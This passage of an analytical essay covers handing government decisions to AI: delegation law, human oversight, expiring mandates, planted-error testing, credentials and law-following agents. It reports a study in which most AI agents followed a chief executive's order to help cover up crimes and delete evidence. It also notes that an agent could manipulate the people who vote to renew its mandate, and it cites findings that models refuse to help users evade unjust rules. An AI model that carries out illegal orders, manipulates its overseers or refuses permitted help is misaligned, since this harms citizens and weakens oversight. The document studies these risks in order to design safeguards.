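Coglianese and Lehr begin with the constitutional rule that Congress may delegate power only if it gives an "intelligible principle" to guide its use. A machine-learning system needs a goal in mathematical form, such as minimising the number of unsafe aircraft that inspectors miss. Officials have to choose that goal, and it will usually be more precise than the instructions they would give a human. Coglianese and Lehr also point out that courts worry about delegation to private companies partly because companies have their own interests, which an algorithm does not have. They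 compare the algorithm to a measuring instrument that an agency uses to carry out its own decision.

Coglianese and Lehr then consider due process, the right to fair procedures. American courts weigh what is at stake for the person, the risk of a mistake, how far better procedures would reduce that risk, and the cost to the government. This test may favour an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes than officials do. An agency can show the algorithm's accuracy by testing it on past cases, but it can rarely test each of its employees as thoroughly.

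Accuracy can be a misleading measure here because some mistakes are worse than others. Suppose officials get 10 out of 100 benefit claims wrong, wrongly refusing four people and wrongly paying six. An algorithm that gets only five wrong is more accurate, but if all five are wrongful refusals, five people who qualify go without money instead of four. Coglianese and Lehr could reply that officials should set a different goal for the algorithm. But officials would then have to decide how many wrongful payments are as bad as one wrongful refusal, which is a political choice that Congress may never have made.

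Their argument also fits a risk score better than it fits the language models that agencies use now. A ministry can tell a language model in plain English to follow the statute, but nobody at the ministry chose a mathematical goal for it, and the supplier trained it for other purposes and limited what it will recommend. This makes it harder to describe the model as an instrument that only measures what officials asked it to. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues object more broadly that the rules on delegation, giving reasons and judicial review still assume a human official, even where AI systems increasingly interpret and carry out policy.

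Federal agencies also have to follow White House memorandum M-25-21, which the Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025. It sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a person oversees the decision. Agencies have to test such systems before using them, assess their impact, train the people who operate them and provide suitable human oversight. Where appropriate, people who receive an unfavorable decision should be able to get a timely human review and appeal. The memorandum gave agencies a year to bring their systems into compliance or stop using them, but an agency's own chief AI officer can waive the requirements. It also gives citizens no new right to sue, so enforcement depends on the agencies themselves.

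### Must an AI agent say what it is?

In the EU, people must usually be told when they are dealing with AI. The law firm COBALT notes that the postponement didn't affect the transparency duties in Article 50 of the AI Act, which have applied since 2 August 2026. Developers must design AI systems that talk to people so that those people know they are talking to AI, unless this is obvious. Anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest must disclose that AI wrote it, unless a person has reviewed it and somebody takes editorial responsibility. A fake local newspaper could use that exception if its owner read the articles before publishing them.

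A voter who knows that an agent is a machine may still not know whom it works for. The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, addresses this by requiring political adverts to identify their sponsor.

The United States has no general federal law of this kind. California's 2018 bot law forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to influence a vote, but only if the operator also means to deceive them about the content of the message. A bot that pretends to be human but tells voters only the truth may therefore be legal. The law applies to public-facing websites and apps, so it may not cover ordinary text messages. In 2024, shortly after voters in New Hampshire got calls in a cloned voice of President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission decided that AI-generated voices count as artificial voices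 under the robocall law, which generally requires the recipient's consent. That decision is about calls and doesn't require a texting agent to say that it is an AI.

Stricter American rules could conflict with freedom of speech. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down an Ohio law that banned anonymous election leaflets, partly because anonymity protects people with unpopular views. A campaign could argue that its automated texts deserve the same protection. But it could comply with a rule requiring the words "this is an automated message" without naming anyone, so such a rule would threaten dissenters much less than the Ohio law did.

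### Can an AI system hold rights?

A legal person can own property, sign contracts, sue and be sued. Companies are legal persons although they have no minds, so whether an AI system should be one doesn't depend only on whether it is conscious. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons", so that they could be responsible for damage they caused. The EU didn't adopt the proposal.

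Some American states have ruled out legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, along with animals, inanimate objects and parts of the environment. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023, and Utah barred its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person in 2024.

The best reason for laws that deny AI systems legal personhood is that personhood could shield the people behind a system from liability. If an AI agent were legally responsible for wrongly cutting off a thousand people's benefits, those people would have to sue an entity that might own nothing. Those who favour personhood reply that the law could require the agent to hold insurance, and that without personhood, victims might get nothing when no human was clearly at fault. But a legislature could require the government agency or supplier to hold the same insurance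 without making the agent a person.

Denying AI legal personhood doesn't prevent it from controlling a company, which is a legal person. The legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that somebody could set up an American limited liability company, write an agreement under which it follows an algorithm's decisions, and then withdraw. The company could go on owning property and signing contracts. Lawyers dispute whether courts would accept this. The state laws also don't stop officials from letting software make their decisions. In Idaho, as elsewhere, an official can sign whatever her software recommends, even if the software has no legal rights.

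### Can people supply the oversight that the law demands?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green reviews 41 policies that call for human oversight. Some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some require that officials keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on a person being able to spot a bad recommendation and correct it, but Green argues that the evidence mostly shows people often can't. Practitioners share some of these doubts. IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs* reports a warning that people don't always judge AI decisions well, partly because they can't always see how a system reached its result.

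Green also objects that oversight can do harm even when the overseer is conscientious. An agency might be unable to justify using a flawed risk score alone, but can justify it by promising that an official will check every case. In the Dutch benefits affair, for example, the manual review made the process look like an ordinary human investigation. If something goes wrong, the public can also blame the reviewing official instead of the managers who bought the system and the company that built it.

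This objection would apply to the Stimson Center's proposal that US law require an identifiable person to review any life-altering decision made by AI and document her reasons for approving or rejecting it. The requirement would give citizens a person to question and written reasons to contest. But an official with no time to read the file could ask the same AI system to write her reasons.

Green would require the agency to justify the system before using it. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm is suitable for this decision at all and provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then approve or reject this justification. A benefits office that planned to rely on caseworkers for oversight would first have to test them with planted errors, as described earlier, and publish how many they caught. If the caseworkers caught 12 out of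 100, the office could not present their review as a safeguard.

The US guidance adopts part of this idea by requiring testing and an impact assessment before an agency uses a high-impact system. But it leaves the approval to the agency and doesn't clearly require it to test how well the human overseers perform. Article 14 also partly covers design, so it doesn't leave everything to the official at the end of the process, but giving an overseer a stop button doesn't show that she will know when to press it.

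One objection to Green's plan is that delay also harms people. Suppose officials decide 50,000 claims a year and get 12% wrong, and an AI system with no human review would get 6% wrong. A year spent on tests and hearings would then mean 3,000 extra mistakes. Green could fairly answer that nobody knows the 6% figure until the system has been tested, and that an agency can run the system alongside its officials without acting on the results. Such a trial wouldn't always take a year, but a small town council might lack the staff to run one.

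Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price object in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) to judging human involvement only by how many errors people catch. A person may also be there to explain a decision, treat the applicant with dignity, take responsibility, or keep things going when the system fails. A caseworker who never makes a decision more accurate might still be the only person who listens to a mother whose benefits have stopped. That is a good reason to have a caseworker, but it doesn't justify telling the mother that somebody has checked the algorithm. Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to state which job they expect the human to do and to provide what that person needs to do it.

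Test results can also go out of date. Caseworkers who catch 70 out of 100 planted errors in a trial may catch far fewer after two years of good advice from the system, or after a manager doubles their workload. The approval Green proposes would therefore have to expire, and a parliament asked to renew it may find that the agency has already dismissed the people who used to do the work.

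## Which forms of delegation keep people in charge?

The law seldom requires an agency to keep staff who could do the work without AI, so an agency that wants such staff has to plan to keep them. It also has to decide which work to hand over to AI. Researchers have proposed many ways to keep officials and voters in charge, but most exist only as models or recommendations. Some could make routine delegation fairly safe at a modest cost, but they help much less with decisions where people disagree about what a good result would be.

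### What should people decide themselves?

Some democratic theorists think people should set the political agenda, form a common will and make the final choice themselves, however good AI becomes. They accept some delegation, since voters already delegate to legislators. But citizens who work out an agenda together have to listen to one another, and may end up caring about more than their own interests. An AI system that calculated the compromise they would have reached would skip that process. When the final choice is made, somebody always loses, and losers have reason to accept the result if they can see how it came about and challenge it. They can follow a vote count, but not the workings of a large neural network, even if its developer publishes every part of it.

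The opposing argument is that rejecting better decisions harms people. If an AI system would judge disability claims more accurately than officials do, every month without it leaves some people short of money they are entitled to, and it is little comfort to them that a human made the mistake. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) accept that preventing tyranny sometimes justifies less efficient government. But they prefer a narrow safeguard to a ban on AI agents in government, partly because officials may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones.

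The first example is a routine permit. A council has debated and passed a rule that allows any garage less than three metres high and at least a metre from the boundary. Measuring a garage does not involve forming a common will, so the theorists have little reason to object if an agent issues the permit in a minute instead of six weeks. They would have a reason if the rule also required the garage to suit the street, because the agent would then be deciding what the street should look like.

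A benefit refusal is harder, since a mistake can leave someone without an income. One solution is to let the agent approve claims but not refuse them. Suppose it approves 85,000 of 100,000 claims a year and passes the rest to officials. At half an hour each, the other 15,000 take 7,500 hours a year, or about five people's work. Most claimants get their money sooner, and nobody is refused before an official has had time to read the file. The agency would have to accept some wrong approvals, though, and could do great harm if it later demanded the money back, as the Dutch tax authority did.

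There may be no agreed standard for judging whether an AI system would be more accurate than a parliament at deciding when to declare an emergency. Whether a week of riots justifies a curfew depends on how much liberty people will give up for order. The declaration may also suspend the procedures people would use to reverse it. But if a dam is about to burst, waiting for a vote could kill people. An AI agent could therefore sound the sirens and open the shelters, which does limited harm if the alarm is false, while parliament still decides whether to grant emergency powers.

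The argument about victims is strongest where people already agree on what counts as a mistake. The theorists have the better case where people disagree about this, because delegating the decision then also means delegating the judgment of what counts as a mistake.

### A minimum number of humans

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions, the groups that can settle a decision. The minimum would differ across high-stakes fields such as democratic governance, military applications and critical infrastructure. The aim is to prevent AI systems from settling a question alone or with one compliant human.

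In the earlier committee of three humans and two copies of an AI model that always vote alike, the copies need only one human vote to pass a motion. Requiring at least two human votes as well as a majority would stop the copies from passing a motion with a single ally. But the copies could still block a motion that two of the humans support, because a motion they oppose needs all three human votes. To prevent that too, the rules would have to let a majority of the humans prevail however the copies vote, which would make the copies advisers.

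Anyone can check whether a committee meets such a minimum, but an official who approves a file every 72 seconds also meets it. Because the recommendation comes from a mathematical model rather than a trial in a working institution, it is unclear how much delay or deadlock a minimum would cause.

### A mandate that runs out

Cancelling a working system takes effort, so it may keep its powers long after anyone last considered whether it should have them. If its mandate has an expiry date, the system stops unless people renew the mandate. The mandate should also be limited in scope, for example to garage permits but not demolition orders, so that the agency has to ask again before extending it.

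*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) formally models such a mandate. In each period, the people an agent affects can spend credits to support or oppose its operation. The model takes the square root of each person's contribution, adds up the roots on each side and squares each total. In one example, five supporters spend 4 credits each and a single objector spends 36. The supporters spend 20 credits in total but score (5 × 2)² = 100 against the objector's 36, so the agent runs.

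Support must also reach a minimum score, so an agent that hardly anyone supports will stop. An agent that passes gets a licence for a limited amount of computing power. Its chips could enforce the licence by shutting down when it expires, although such hardware is still only a prototype. A separate safety limit caps the agent's computing power however popular it is.

A new agent needs a bigger lead over its opponents than one that is already running. Chandra and colleagues want this gap partly to prevent an agent from constantly switching on and off, but it also favours existing agents. If starting requires a lead of 50 and continuing requires 20, an existing agent with a lead of 30 keeps its mandate, while a new agent with the same lead could not start.

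The scoring also fails if people can invent supporters. If the objector posed as six people who each spent 6 credits, his score would rise from 36 to 216 and he would win. Chandra and colleagues assume that somebody has verified that each participant is a distinct person. They call manipulation by the agent of the people who vote on its renewal the central unsolved problem, and leave open what to do about it. They also exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm, because a vote at the end of the period would come too late.

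A parliament could get much of the benefit from an ordinary law that lapses after two years. It would need time and evidence to review the law properly, or renewal would become a formality. It also couldn't credibly threaten to let the law lapse unless someone else could take over issuing permits immediately.

### Several advisers, and a record of what they said

A single model that advises every office can spread the same bias to all of them. Schneier and Sanders argue that democracies should use AI to decentralise power. They are open to judges choosing their own AI tools, but worry about a large technology company running one dominant product throughout the judiciary.

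Suppose a ministry asks three AI systems to choose the best bid for each contract, and each system is wrong on 10% of contracts. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be wrong on only one contract in a thousand. They will disagree on about 27% of contracts, and officials can check those more closely. But if all three systems share half of their mistakes, they will be wrong together on 5% of contracts and disagree on only about 14%. The second case is probably more realistic, since models tend to make similar mistakes. A ministry should test how often its advisers fail together before paying for three of them. It also has to prevent officials from choosing whichever answer they like best when the systems disagree.

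Plural advice helps the official who receives it, but outsiders can't judge it without records. A useful record would include the prompts, the exact model version, its answers, the options it dropped and what the official changed. A lawyer for a losing bidder could then ask the same model the same question with one detail altered, such as the company's name.

Written reasons for a decision do not replace such a record. Schneier and Sanders note that a judge may not have to disclose consulting an AI system. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report research finding that judicial opinions often deliberately leave out parts of the reasoning behind them.

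The records may reveal bidders' trade secrets, and a minister who expects her opponents to read her half-formed questions may ask them on her private phone instead. Auditors could see the records immediately, with public access delayed until the contract is awarded, or longer for sensitive subjects. The German and British freedom of information requests described earlier suggest that a ministry also needs a clear duty to keep these records.

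### Testing the reviewers and practising without AI

Airports already test their staff with planted errors, using software that adds fake weapons to X-ray images of real bags. A ministry that tested its reviewers this way would need a lot of cases. If officials catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true success rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 80%. If they catch 120 of 200, it is probably between 53% and 67%. A department that awards forty contracts a year has too few cases for such a test, though a large benefits office can run one every month.

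Testing officials with planted errors is useful only if the office responds to bad results, for example by giving officials fewer files or better information. If managers punish officials for every planted error they miss, officials may learn to reject good advice as well.

Planted errors can't show whether officials could do the work without AI. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations maintain the expertise to do so. Occasional drills with the AI system switched off would reveal gaps in that expertise, but they might not preserve it.

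In the earlier model of skill and practice, it is better to concentrate practice in a few people than to spread it across everyone. Suppose the permit office's 20 officials spend a fifth of their combined working time deciding files without AI. If each of them does so one day a week, they all lose their skill in the long run. If four of them never use AI, those four keep 80% of their skill. They could also teach the others, and their independent decisions would help the office estimate the AI system's error rate.

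Under this arrangement, the office would need about four extra staff to keep up, because each official decides 400 files a day with AI and 48 without. That is a large increase for an office of 20, but it would need 167 officials to do everything without AI. Before relying on such figures, an office would have to measure how quickly its own staff forget.

### Who is taking part in a political contest?

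Expiry dates and planted errors depend on one institution controlling the AI system. In an election or a public consultation, anyone can send an agent, so the first problem is finding out who is taking part.

A credential that proves someone is human could keep an AI swarm off a local forum. A passport office or another trusted body would check the person once and issue a digital credential. Cryptography can let her prove to a forum that she holds the credential without revealing her name. It can also give her a single, different pseudonym for each website, so she can open only one account per forum and nobody can link her accounts across forums. The operator who added 100 invented residents to the debate about the bypass would then need 100 real people's credentials.

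He might be able to rent credentials. A real resident could also let an AI system write everything she posts, so the credential proves only that a person stands behind the account. Privacy is a serious concern too, because a poorly built system could let the issuer or a hacker find out what everyone posts. A government could also silence its critics by revoking their credentials. If 95% of a town's 10,000 adults can easily get a credential, the 500 who would struggle are likely to include many people with no passport, smartphone or fixed address. A forum could reduce this harm by labelling verified accounts instead of banning the others, and a council could keep accepting comments in person.

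An agent also needs its own credential, since a human's credential doesn't show voters whom the agent works for. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss "agent IDs" that would certify how well an agent follows the law, and suggest that government agents could refuse to deal with agents that lack them. An ID could also name the person or organization the agent works for. A phone company might then deliver a campaign's automated texts only if they carried a registered ID, and show voters the campaign's name.

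Registration works best when somebody controls access, as a phone company does. It would not have exposed the owner of the fake newspapers in Michigan, who had no reason to register and could publish on the open web. Owners could also stay hidden by registering through a shell company. And a public register could endanger dissidents who use agents to organise protests. Sealing their names unless a court orders their release would help only where the courts are independent.

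Neither kind of credential helps a voter who can't afford a good agent. A government could provide agents to citizens, as it provides libraries or legal aid. These agents could explain a bill, help someone appeal against a benefit refusal or draft a reply to a 900-page port plan.

But a fishing cooperative may not trust an agent from the ministry that wants to build the port. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) discusses similar conflicts in business, such as a platform that tells a customer's agent to favour certain sellers even when they are more expensive. It argues that an agent should be loyal to whoever it acts for, except when that would break the law. To make agents more loyal to citizens, a government could pay for them but let citizens choose the supplier, and an independent body could check that nobody instructs the agents to favour the government. The government would also have to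 pay for human help for people who don't want an agent or can't use one.

### Agents that refuse unlawful orders

O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents in government should be loyal to their principals only within the law. Such an agent would refuse illegal orders and would not use illegal means to carry out legal ones. They call an agent without these limits an "AI henchman".

In their example of the danger, a prisoner needs medicine every day for a month to save his eyesight. After he is rude to a guard, the warden forges a doctor's note telling the pharmacy to stop the medicine, which permanently damages the prisoner's sight. He can't sue the state, because it has immunity. But he can sue the warden under a federal civil rights law, and the state will probably pay the damages on the warden's behalf.

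If an AI agent ran the prison and did the same thing, he couldn't sue the agent, because the civil rights law applies only to a "person". The state would have no damages to pay on its behalf, and the pharmacy staff wouldn't be liable because the agent deceived them. He would have nobody to sue for the loss of his sight, only because software replaced an official. A legislature could fix part of this by letting him sue the state. O'Keefe and colleagues support such changes, but to prevent the harm, they would also require agents to pass a test of obedience to the law before taking sensitive government jobs. Courts could also cancel orders that came from agents without these limits.

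Some existing models refuse illegal instructions, but many don't. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put AI agents in a simulated company whose chief executive told them to help cover up crimes, and ran the scenario ten times with each model. The agents obeyed in most runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Claude Sonnet 4 refused every time, while DeepSeek v3.2 refused once and Z.ai's GLM 4.7 never did. This suggests that developers can train models to refuse, although how a model responds to a chief executive may not predict how it would respond to a minister.

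Ten refusals are also weak evidence of reliability. A model that obeyed illegal orders a quarter of the time would have about a 6% chance of refusing ten in a row. To be reasonably confident that an agent obeys fewer than one such order in a thousand, a government would need about 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests would have to include excuses a real usurper might use, such as a fake court ruling or an invented attack.

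### Who would interpret the law?

An order to destroy evidence is clearly illegal, but other cases depend on how an agent interprets the law. Suppose a law gives housing aid to people who live alone, and a woman's adult son sleeps at her flat two nights a week. An agent could interpret the wording strictly or consider what the law was meant to achieve. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this choice in their workshop report, and note that some legal rules also divide costs and benefits between groups such as consumers and companies. Whoever decides how an agent interprets the law for every claim may affect more people than most judges do.

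O'Keefe and colleagues fear that agents relying on their own reading of the law might act on radically unorthodox conclusions. Having agents predict how a court would rule seems more natural, since that ties them to a human authority. But many rules that bind a government rarely reach a court. An agent would also have to disregard some accurate predictions, such as that a judge will take a bribe or that the president will pardon the agent.

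The American president poses a harder problem, because he can issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. If AI agents must accept his interpretations, he can declare his own orders legal, even though the agents are supposed to restrain him. If they may reject them, software can overrule an elected president about what the law means. The courts could decide such disputes, but then a single judge might change how every agent in the government behaves. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest giving these cases to panels of judges chosen at random from around the country.

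*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares AI models with judges. When several interpretations fit the earlier cases, a judge must draw on values such as justice to choose between them, and a model has to do something similar. Unless a legislature or court has settled the question, the model's values will come largely from its developer's training.

O'Keefe and colleagues could reply that developers already choose their models' values, and that laws at least come from elected legislatures. Their proposal would take power from developers where the law is clear but leave them much of it where the law is vague. Agents could pass unclear cases to human lawyers, but doing so every time would save little work. Some workshop participants worried that giving AI agents legal duties would distract attention from the companies that build them. Others doubted that an agent could have duties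 without any rights, such as a right to appeal. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, searches Spanish law for an existing legal category that might fit such an agent.

Agents that obey the law protect citizens only as well as the law does. A leader who controls parliament can pass a law that bans opposition newspapers and then order agents to enforce it. Human officials might delay or ignore violations, as they sometimes do with bad laws, while agents could enforce it fully and at once. Citizens' own agents might not help them resist either. *Blind Refusal* (2026) reports that language models refuse to help users evade unjust, absurd and illegitimate rules. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that an agent should probably sometimes be able to do things that may be illegal, but they don't settle when.

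Even so, law-following agents would be valuable against a leader who tries to cancel an election without first changing the law. They would refuse to help, so he would have to get a new law passed in public, which would give courts, journalists and voters more time to react.

### The minister's forty contracts

These designs would help the transport minister who signed forty AI-ranked contracts in one afternoon, but some would help more than others. Requiring a minimum number of humans would change nothing, because every award already needs her signature. Telling her which contracts to read would help most.

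Suppose she uses the three systems from the earlier example, which share half of their mistakes. They would disagree on about six contracts. In a four-hour afternoon, she could spend half an hour on each of those and a quarter of an hour on each of four others picked at random. With a single system, she would have had about four wrong recommendations and no idea which contracts to check. With three, about two of those mistakes would cause a disagreement she could investigate. All three systems would make the other two mistakes, and her random checks would probably miss them.

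| Design | What it would change for her | What would remain |
|---|---|---|
| Limited mandate | Parliament allows AI rankings only for road repairs, and only for two years | Members may renew it without looking at the results |
| Records | Bidders and auditors can see which bids the systems dropped and why | Somebody has to read the records and have the power to reopen an award |
| Planted errors | She learns whether her staff notice bad rankings | Forty contracts are too few for a reliable test, unless her staff practise on old ones |
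| Officials who work without AI | They rank a few contracts themselves and could take over the rest slowly | Their salaries are an easy target for budget cuts |
| Law-following agents | An agent refuses to rig an award | It may obey if a favour to loyal districts looks like a lawful regional policy |

If a system dropped a company's bid because of an unusual format, records would let the company discover the reason and complain before work on the road began. Records would not help a company that never bid because somebody had threatened its owner.

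Under any of these designs, someone still has to decide how much a lower price should count against faster delivery or work for local firms. If the supplier chose those weights, three accurate systems would only apply the supplier's choice more consistently. The minister could set the weights herself before she sees any bids, publish them and defend them in parliament. That might take her longer than signing the forty awards, but it would determine the outcome of more of them.
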